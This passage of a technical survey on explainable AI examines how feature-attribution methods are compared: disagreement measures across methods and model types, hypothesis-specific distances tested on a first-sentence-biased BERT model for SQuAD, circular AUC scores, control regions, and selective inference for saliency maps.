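Suppose this vector is (1, 0) for any part of a zebra crossing and (0, 1) for any part of a car. Then $F_W$ is (1, 0) if all the attribution is on the crossing, wherever the crossing is, and (0, 1) if it is all on the car, even if the heatmap is the same. Comparing these averages therefore shows whether two attributions fall on the same kind of object, without bounding boxes. But the vectors come from the classifier under study, so if it represents crossings and striped awnings alike, the averages will be alike too.

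### Euclidean distance compared with top features

Müller and colleagues tested how much the choice of measure matters for networks that are almost equally accurate. They trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on AG News. Networks trained on the same dataset differed only in their random starting weights. They kept those with accuracy within 5% of the best, which left 99 for dry beans, 100 for breast cancer, 51 for radar signals from the ionosphere, and all 20 for AG News.

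Müller and colleagues then compared the networks' attributions using Euclidean distance, with and without absolute values, and disagreement in the top features, with and without signs. In most cases, one type of measure gave a much higher average than the other, and which was higher depended on the dataset and the attribution method. That alone is weak evidence that the measures conflict, because their scales differ. The disagreement measures are shares, while large Euclidean distances were divided by the largest one observed.

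Their comparison of attribution methods is more convincing because it depends only on order. For each network, they ranked the ten possible pairs of five methods from most to least alike. On the bean and breast-cancer data, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients were the second most similar pair by Euclidean distance for every network. The same pair typically came last when ranked by disagreement in top features, possibly because both methods gave small values, so their attributions were close together even when they ordered the features differently.

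They also measured how similar these rankings were from one network to another, using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings.

| Measure | AG News | Dry beans | Breast cancer | Ionosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top features | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Top features with signs | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The Euclidean rankings were more stable, but this doesn't make Euclidean distance the better measure. If one method's values are always much larger than another's, the distance between them is always large too, so the ranking mainly reflects the methods' units. The correlations in the table are also too high on average, because Müller and colleagues left out those that were not statistically significant, and weak correlations are rarely significant with only ten pairs to rank.

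They advise practitioners not to rely on either type of measure alone unless they know which one suits the context. Someone testing a hypothesis about explanations often does know, because the hypothesis determines whether values or only ranks matter.

### What disagreement between methods means

Of the 25 data scientists Krishna interviewed, 21 had often encountered disagreement between explanations, which suggests that it is common. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was offered and gradient × input in 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave were that an explanation matched their intuition, so confirmation bias may have influenced their choices.

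In the study's best-known figure, 86% of responses showed either arbitrary rules for resolving disagreements or no way to resolve them. This figure comes from the 14 participants who said they encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as preferring a favourite method; five had no answer; and two would measure how faithful each explanation was.

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) argues that much of the disagreement comes from different baselines. In one example, the outcome is a sum of terms that includes $x_1$, with an average of 0, and $x_2$, with an average of 2. For an input with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2.5$, a method with a baseline of zero attributes 1 to $x_1$ and 2.5 to $x_2$. A method whose baseline is the average input attributes 1 to $x_1$ and 0.5 to $x_2$, so the top feature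 changes from $x_2$ to $x_1$.

Koenen and Wright correlate attributions one feature at a time, across many inputs. In one example, two methods' values for $x_2$ always differ by exactly 2, so their correlation is 1. In simulations with 12 features and 200 repetitions per setting, most methods other than plain gradients correlated well with the true effects when the data had standard scaling, but the methods disagreed when Koenen and Wright ranked the features within each input.

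They present this as contradicting the disagreement problem, but correlating by feature removes much of the disagreement that Krishna's measures detect. The correlation stays the same if one method doubles every value of one feature and halves every value of another, which could easily change the top feature. The simulations also had no correlated features or interactions, and there is good reason for methods to diverge when these are present.

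How well a method scored also depended on the measure. Plain gradients did badly at recovering a feature's effect on a particular input, but they separated relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly when effects were linear, because a relevant feature has a nonzero slope even when its value is average.

Sarpong and Commey hold that disagreement is informative only if the methods share a value function (the rule for what the model outputs when some features are absent), a baseline, a path between baseline and input, and a distribution of perturbations. Otherwise, the methods measure different things. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that even a single method can give different attributions when its settings vary.

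The word "only" makes the condition too strong, though the condition does guard against treating every difference as an error. Take the model $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, with a baseline of 0. Integrated Gradients gives the feature 1, which is the full rise in the output. Gradient × input gives it 0, because the output is flat at $x = 2$. The methods use different rules, but someone who knows those rules can still infer from the disagreement that the model isn't linear between 0 and 2. If two methods shared every assumption, any difference would often come from sampling error or a bug, which reveals nothing about the model.

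Agreement is also ambiguous because networks can be trained to produce it. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks so that plain gradients and Integrated Gradients gave similar attributions. On housing data, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods rose from 87% to 96%, and agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training did not target, rose from 56% to 79%. They acknowledge that agreement does not in itself make a model more interpretable, but they suspect that the training makes networks closer to linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau showed that attributions closely reflect the gradient when a model is nearly linear. If the networks do become closer to linear, the training would make the attributions more reliable by changing the model.

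### Disagreement between kinds of model

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, preprint, March 2026) shows how strongly the reported amount of disagreement depends on how disagreement is defined. Thackshanaramana compared the SHAP values of four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets. He kept the inputs for which all five models predicted the same label, on average 68.3% of the test data, and calculated Spearman's correlation for each pair of models. This gave 93,510 comparisons, ten for each of 9,351 inputs.

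| Definition of disagreement | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| At least one of the top three features differs | 76.8% |
| Spearman's correlation below 0.7 | 57.7% |
| Spearman's correlation below 0.5 | 35.4% |
| Spearman's correlation below 0.3 | 18.0% |
| No top-three feature in common | 8.0% |

The figures for the top three features come from 20 of the datasets. The preprint's headline figure is 35.4%, but a cutoff of 0.5 is easier to exceed by chance in datasets with fewer features. Two random rankings exceed it about 21% of the time in one of the datasets, which has four features, and practically never in another, which has 856.

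A worked example in the preprint uses a COMPAS defendant whom all the models rated high-risk. The table shows the features' shares of the attribution for two of those models.

| Feature | XGBoost (trees) | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | 38% | 29% |
| Age | 24% | 42% |
| Charge degree | 18% | 8% |
| Juvenile felonies | 11% | not listed |
| Sex | 9% | 16% |
| Race | not listed | 5% |

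The two models share four of their top five features, so their feature agreement is 80%. Their rank agreement is zero because no feature has the same position in both. Thackshanaramana gives a Spearman correlation of 0.30, but the listed shares already add up to 100% for each model. If the missing entries are zero, the correlation is 0.66, which is above the cutoff. The figure of 0.30 could be right only if the list leaves out signs or other features.

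He mainly claims that the kind of model drives the disagreement. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. Some gap is plausible because a linear model cannot represent interactions. But he computed exact SHAP values for the trees and estimated those for logistic regression from 1,000 samples, so the tree-logistic pairs also differed in how the values were calculated. When he used LIME for all models on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. He attributes this to LIME's linear approximations, which could also explain the smaller gap.

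A follow-up experiment compared XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds. Their attributions had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.37 between XGBoost and logistic regression. With its default settings, XGBoost does no random sampling, so changing the seed produces the same model. The perfect correlation therefore doesn't rule out chance differences in training, though Thackshanaramana regards it as his central result because it seems to. His comparison of neural networks is a better test, because their random starting weights lead to different models. Pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of 0.55, hardly more than the 0.51 between neural networks and trees.

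## Distances built from the hypothesis being tested

Someone with a particular hypothesis can compare attributions using only the number that the hypothesis is about, without searching for a general measure of agreement. Cinà and colleagues did this for images when they reduced each heatmap to the share of attribution on an object.

Let $h(u)$ be any number that one can calculate from the attribution of case $u$ and, if necessary, from its input. The distance between two cases $u$ and $v$ is

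$$d_h(u,v) = |h(u) - h(v)|.$$

The behaviour condition B then usually sets a threshold for $h$:

| Behaviour condition | A suitable $h$ |
|---|---|
| Blood pressure has a positive SHAP value | the SHAP value of blood pressure |
| Blood pressure matters more than any other feature | its absolute SHAP value minus the largest of the others |
| At most two features have SHAP values above 1 in absolute size | the number of features that do |
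| At least 30% of the attribution is on the first sentence | the first sentence's share |

The construction also works for hypotheses that are not local. For example, the hypothesis that blood pressure matters more than any other feature depends on all the features.

### A pseudometric from any number

The distance $d_h$ is a pseudometric whatever $h$ is. Every case is at distance zero from itself, and swapping $u$ and $v$ changes only the sign inside the absolute value. The triangle inequality follows from adding and subtracting $h(v)$:

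$$|h(u)-h(w)| = |h(u)-h(v)+h(v)-h(w)| \le |h(u)-h(v)| + |h(v)-h(w)|.$$

It is rarely a metric, because many different attributions have the same $h$. In the two heatmaps below, bold entries mark the zebra crossing.

$$\begin{pmatrix} \mathbf{6} & \mathbf{0} & 0 & 0 \\ \mathbf{0} & \mathbf{0} & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 6 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & \mathbf{1} & \mathbf{1} \\ 0 & 0 & \mathbf{1} & \mathbf{1} \end{pmatrix}$$

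The crossing gets 6 of the 12 units of attribution in the left picture and, in absolute value, 4 of the 8 in the right. Its share is 50% in both, so the distance based on that share is zero. But the Euclidean distance between the two attributions is 8.9, and the background raises the output in one picture and lowers it in the other.

These differences are irrelevant to the hypothesis "at least 30% of the attribution is on the crossing", so it is an advantage that the distance ignores them. The distance can also compare attributions for different inputs, even pictures of different sizes, because each case has its own value of $h$ and the pixels don't have to be matched between pictures.

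The same hypothesis can lead to different distances. A share is at least 30% exactly when its logarithm is at least log 0.3, so either could serve as $h$. Suppose the reference has a share of 20%, and two other pictures have shares of 10% and 38%. The picture at 10% is closer in percentage points (10 compared with 18), but the picture at 38% is closer on the logarithmic scale, because 38% is 1.9 times the reference share and 10% is half of it. Validity is the same for both choices of $h$, but the median distance and the semantic-match AUC can change.

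### A model that looks at the first sentence

Cinà and colleagues tested whether this kind of distance could expose a text model with a known bias. They used SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. Each answer is a stretch of words from the passage, and a model has to predict where it starts and ends.

The biased model comes from *Look at the First Sentence*, by Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020). They trained BERT, a widely used language model, only on the 28,263 of SQuAD's 87,599 training questions whose answers are in the first sentence. The table gives the model's F1 score, which measures how much the words of the predicted and correct answers overlap.

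| Training questions | Answer in first sentence | Answer elsewhere | All test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only answers in the first sentence | 85.8% | 12.1% | 37.5% |
| All | 88.7% | 88.6% | 88.6% |

Trained on the same number of questions drawn at random, BERT scored 85.1% overall, so the smaller training set was not the cause. Ko and colleagues established the bias without using attributions, which makes it a good test for methods that use them.

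Cinà and colleagues trained a biased model in the same way, and an unbiased one on about as many questions with answers spread evenly over the passage. They then calculated the first sentence's share of the attribution for each validation question:

1. Compute SHAP values for every token (a word or part of a word), once for the predicted start of the answer and once for its end.
2. Add up the values within each sentence and divide by the total for the passage, leaving out the question.
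3. Average the shares for the start and the end. If the predicted answer has several tokens, average over those too.

They took absolute values for pictures but do not mention doing so here. They dropped about 10% of the validation questions because of a software bug that affected some questions containing proper names. Including the question's own tokens in the totals gave similar results.

The main hypothesis was that at least $z$% of the attribution is on the first sentence, for $z$ from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. Any case that satisfied it could be the reference.

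| Measure | Biased model | Unbiased model |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance | small and stable, lowest at $z$ = 50%, then rising to 0.4 | rises with $z$ and varies much more |
| Semantic-match AUC | drops at $z$ = 50% | low at $z$ = 10% |

Cinà and colleagues infer that the first sentence typically gets about half of the biased model's attribution and about 10% of the unbiased model's. An AUC drops when many cases lie just above and just below the threshold, because those cases are all about equally far from the reference.

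A second hypothesis added the conditions that the answer is not in the first sentence and that the prediction is wrong. The curves looked much the same, and no case satisfied this hypothesis for thresholds above 80%. A third hypothesis required a correct prediction and an answer in the first sentence. The two models behaved alike, as they should, since even an unbiased model has to use the first sentence when the answer is there.

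The appendix contains a simpler result, a histogram of the first sentence's share for each model. The share is mostly above 50% for the biased model and mostly between 10% and 20% for the unbiased one, which is enough to separate the models without a distance or a reference explanation.

The curves add no information to the histogram, because they can be calculated from the list of shares. Five made-up shares for each model are enough to imitate the median-distance curves. Suppose the biased model has shares of 0.45, 0.52, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.95, and the unbiased model has shares of 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.95. The table gives the median distance for a typical reference, meaning the median over all references that reach the threshold.

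| Threshold | Biased model | Unbiased model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.065 |
| 50% | 0.075 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The biased model's value stays low up to 50% and then rises to 0.40, like the published curve. It rises because a higher threshold leaves only references with large shares, which are far from most cases. The attributions are the same at every threshold.

The histogram also shows that choosing a threshold by intuition is risky. The road example required 80% of the attribution to fall on the zebra crossing. Most of the biased model's shares are probably below 80%, since a median distance of 0.4 from references near 100% puts the typical share at about 60%. A hypothesis with an 80% threshold would therefore have had low validity, even though the model almost always fails when the answer is outside the first sentence.

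### When arithmetic fixes the AUC

In the SQuAD experiment, the first sentence's share determines both which cases satisfy the hypothesis and the distances between cases. The AUC measures how well those distances predict which cases satisfy the hypothesis, so it compares the share with itself.

Suppose five cases have shares of 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.40, and the hypothesis requires at least 0.10. Three cases satisfy it and two fail, which makes six pairs of one satisfying case and one failure. With 0.40 as the reference, the satisfying cases are at distances 0, 0.20 and 0.28, and the failures are at 0.32 and 0.35. Every satisfying case is closer, so the AUC is 1. With 0.12 as the reference, the satisfying cases are at 0, 0.08 and 0.28, and the failures are at 0.04 and 0.07. Only the reference is closer than the failures, which gives two correct pairs out of six and an AUC of 0.33.

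| Reference | AUC | AUC without the reference itself | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 0.28 |

The two scores also conflict. The reference with the smallest median distance, which suggests the most coherent explanations, has the lowest AUC.

One can work out in advance which references guarantee an AUC of 1. Let $t$ be the threshold, $r$ the reference's share and $M$ the largest share of any case. Every failure has a share below $t$, so its distance from the reference is more than $r-t$. Satisfying cases below the reference are at most $r-t$ away, and those above it are at most $M-r$ away. The AUC must therefore be 1 if $M - r \le r - t$, which is the same as

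$$r \ge \frac{t+M}{2}.$$

In the example, the right side is 0.25, and only the reference at 0.40 exceeds it.

For a hypothesis of the form "less than $t$", the AUC must be 1 whenever $r$ is below $t/2$. Because shares cannot be negative, every satisfying case is then less than $t-r$ from $r$, and every failure is at least $t-r$ from it. For the red shape in MALeViC, for example, any reference under 2.5% guaranteed an AUC of 1 for "less than 5%".

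When the reference doesn't guarantee a perfect score, the AUC depends on the data, but 0.5 is still the wrong baseline for chance. Suppose the shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are unrelated to the model's behavior. If the threshold is 0.5 and the reference is a random satisfying case, the expected AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Half of the possible references are above 0.75 and give an AUC of exactly 1. For the SQuAD hypothesis about wrong predictions, the biased model's AUC was above 0.95 for thresholds below 40%, which is impressive only if it is compared with 0.5.

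Making the distance fit the hypothesis even more closely would remove the remaining information from the AUC. A share of 0.40 satisfies "at least 0.10" as well as a share of 0.12 does, so one might replace $h$ with $\min(h, t)$, which treats all shares above the threshold as equal to it. All satisfying cases would then be at distance zero from one another and at a positive distance from every failure, so the AUC would be 1 for any model with at least one success and one failure. The median distance would still be useful because it would measure how far the typical case falls short of the threshold.

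An AUC can provide new information only if the distance uses more than $h$. In the synthetic experiment with three features, B concerned only the SHAP value of $x_1$, but the distance also included that of $x_3$. The AUC therefore depended partly on whether points that satisfied B also had similar SHAP values for $x_3$. That is an empirical question, but the answer may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether B holds.

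Statisticians call a related mistake circular analysis or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* defines it as using the same data first to characterise the variables and then to draw statistical inferences from them. In its example, researchers find no overall change in the firing rates of neurons after a manipulation. When they split the neurons by initial activity, they find that the quiet ones became more active. Chance variation can produce this pattern, because a neuron that happened to be quiet in the first measurement will usually be more active in the next.

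New measurements would reveal the neuron researchers' mistake but not the problem with the AUC, because the share would still define both the labels and the distances for any new cases.

### What resampling the reference repairs

Drawing the reference repeatedly, as Cinà and colleagues suggest, shows how unstable a score is. In the example with five cases, it gives AUCs of 0.33, 0.67 and 1. A reader who sees all three will not mistake the 1 for a property of the model, and a researcher can no longer pick the reference that gives the best score.

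Resampling the reference does not remove the circularity, because each new reference uses the same $h$ for labels and distances. If more than half of the cases that satisfy "less than 5%" have shares under 2.5%, the median AUC over all references is always 1. With evenly spread shares and a threshold of 0.5, the AUC of 0.92 already averages over resampled references.

One can also compare the observed AUCs with those from a control, such as an untrained network or heatmaps made without the model. But the control's shares may be distributed differently, so one would have to look at both distributions to interpret the comparison, which makes the AUC unnecessary.

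### Testing the number directly

For a hypothesis about a single number, the simplest approach is to report that number's distribution. In the SQuAD experiment, both models sometimes gave the first sentence more than 90% of the attribution, and Cinà and colleagues expect these cases to be questions whose answers are in that sentence. One could check this by drawing separate histograms of the first sentence's share for questions with answers inside and outside it.

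Both models answered the same questions, so one can also subtract the unbiased model's share from the biased model's for each question. This removes differences between passages, such as an unusually long first sentence. One can summarize the separation in a single score by calculating the probability that a random question has a higher share with the biased model than a random question has with the unbiased one. For the ten made-up shares, this probability is 0.82. It is also an AUC, but here 0.5 does mean chance, because the label is the name of the model and does not depend on the share.

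**Validity with sharpness.** Validity does not require a distance, and checking sharpness guards against a threshold that almost anything would reach. Zhou and colleagues defined sharpness for single words, but it can be adapted to sentences by measuring how often a random sentence does not get more than half of its passage's attribution. If shares cannot be negative, at most one sentence per passage can get more than half. In passages of five sentences, the rule "the first sentence gets more than half" therefore has a sharpness of at least 80%, so high validity would be informative.

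**Control regions.** A uniform attribution gives each sentence a share equal to its proportion of the words. In passages of five to ten equally long sentences, that share is 10% to 20%. The unbiased model typically gives the first sentence a share in this range, about what its length would predict, and the biased model gives it at least 2.5 times as much.

For pictures, one can swap the bounding boxes by laying each picture's box over the other pictures' heatmaps and recalculating the shares. The table gives made-up results for three pictures of the same size.

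| | Box from picture 1 | Box from picture 2 | Box from picture 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap 1 | 40% | 10% | 15% |
| Heatmap 2 | 20% | 35% | 10% |
| Heatmap 3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |

With the correct boxes, the average share is 35%. The five other ways to assign one box to each heatmap give averages from 10% to 23%. The correct assignment therefore has the highest average, which would happen by chance one time in six. With 20 pictures there are far too many assignments to list, but a few thousand random ones are enough to estimate this probability accurately.

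Swapping keeps the boxes' sizes and usual positions, so a large box or a central subject cannot explain a high result. A method that highlights conspicuous objects without using the model would still pass, so controls such as an edge map are also necessary.

Attribution methods may also favour certain positions in a text. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests for this with artificial texts of 20 tokens, made from elements such as "table", "the" and a full stop, in which neither the position nor the type of a token should help to predict the label. If a method still favours the first tokens across repeated runs, the preference comes from something other than the task. In the SQuAD experiment, comparison with the unbiased model gives some protection against this problem because the same method explained both models, but a first-sentence share from one model alone would lack that protection.

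A researcher who tries ten thresholds and reports the best one has tested ten hypotheses. Choosing $h$, the threshold and any regions on separate data prevents tuning them to chance patterns in the test data. Zhou and colleagues, for example, wrote and tuned their sentiment rules on 300 sentences and scored them on 1,910 others. Separate data does not fix an AUC that uses $h$ twice.

The cases in the evaluation set may also be less independent than they look. Kuturin and colleagues had 368 edited pictures based on 217 scenes. They estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole scenes and recalculating their scores, which gave intervals 5% to 64% wider than resampling edited pictures. SQuAD has several questions for many passages, so evaluations on it should resample whole passages.

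### Several numbers for each region

A single share loses the attribution's sign and arrangement. A list of several numbers can keep more of this information, and the Euclidean distance between such lists is still a pseudometric on attributions. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, a July 2026 study by Schlegel and Hänsch, takes a similar approach for a network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images. Floods have different shapes in every image, so comparing the heatmaps pixel by pixel would make little sense.

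Schlegel and Hänsch instead calculate the mean and standard deviation of the attribution separately for water and background. They also measure each pixel's distance from the water's edge, counting it as negative inside the water, and make a histogram of attribution against that distance. They then compare the average histograms for five ways of altering a patch of the image.

The histograms were similar whether patches were replaced with the average background value, a random value typical of the surroundings or a patch from another image. Shuffling the pixels within a patch gave a different histogram, with the attribution concentrated along the water's edge. This pattern might not show up in the share of attribution on water, because an edge has water on one side and background on the other.

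The three similar methods agreed with each other, but their heatmaps were unfaithful for some groups of images. In those groups, all three ranked background above water. When Schlegel and Hänsch deleted regions in that order, the network's output barely changed until they reached the water.

They formed these groups partly from the attributions, using the four means and standard deviations along with three properties of the flood's extent and shape. Part of the difference in attribution between the groups therefore comes from how the groups were formed. The differences also recurred with kinds of replacement that were not used to form the groups, which is better evidence, though the images were the same.

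### When the heatmap selects the region

The tests above use regions that someone marked without looking at the heatmap. If the heatmap is used to select the region, an ordinary significance test gives false alarms too often. Suppose a picture consists of ten pixels of independent standard normal noise. Someone highlights the pixel with the largest absolute value and tests whether its true value is zero, at the 5% level. The test gives a false alarm whenever any of the ten pixels exceeds 1.96 in absolute value, which happens 40% of the time.

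Selective inference corrects for this by taking the selection into account. If the highlighted pixel has a value of 2.2, the ordinary p-value is 0.028. But if the next largest absolute value is 1.9, the pixel must have exceeded 1.9 to be selected. Given that, the probability of exceeding 2.2 is 0.028/0.057, or about 0.48, which is no evidence of anything unusual.

Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025), in *si4onnx*, provide software that does this for neural networks. It computes

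$$p = P_{H_0}\bigl(|T(X)| > |T(x)| \;\big|\; \mathcal{M}_X = \mathcal{M}_x,\; \mathcal{Q}_X = \mathcal{Q}_x\bigr).$$

Here $x$ is the observed image, $X$ is a random image under the null hypothesis $H_0$, and $T$ is the difference between the highlighted region and a comparison region, which can be the background, the immediate neighbourhood or the same area in a reference image. The conditions require $X$ to produce the same highlighted region $\mathcal{M}$ and to agree with $x$ in $\mathcal{Q}$, the part of the image that is independent of $T$. In examples with brain scans, ordinary p-values were wrongly significant for highlighted regions in healthy people, while selective p-values were not.

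The method requires normally distributed noise with a known or separately estimated covariance, and a network that can be broken down into piecewise linear functions. A more basic limit for testing hypotheses about explanations is that $T$ compares pixel values, such as the brightness of a scan, rather than attributions. A significant result means that the highlighted region really looks different, but the model may not have relied on it.

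Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference*, apply the same approach to these networks, using recordings of brain activity as their example. They call double dipping unavoidable there because a heatmap explains one input, and there is no second copy of that input to test on. But hypotheses about explanations concern many inputs, so researchers can usually choose a region or threshold using some inputs and test it on others.

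Choosing a reference can also be a form of selection. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (2026) compares an instance with the medoid of its nearest neighbours, which is the neighbour with the smallest total distance to the others. Its p-value accounts for both the search for neighbours and the choice of medoid. Using the medoid of the satisfying cases as the reference explanation would tend to make the median distance look small, because a medoid is chosen for being close to the other cases. Drawing the reference at random, as Cinà and colleagues do, avoids that bias without a special test.
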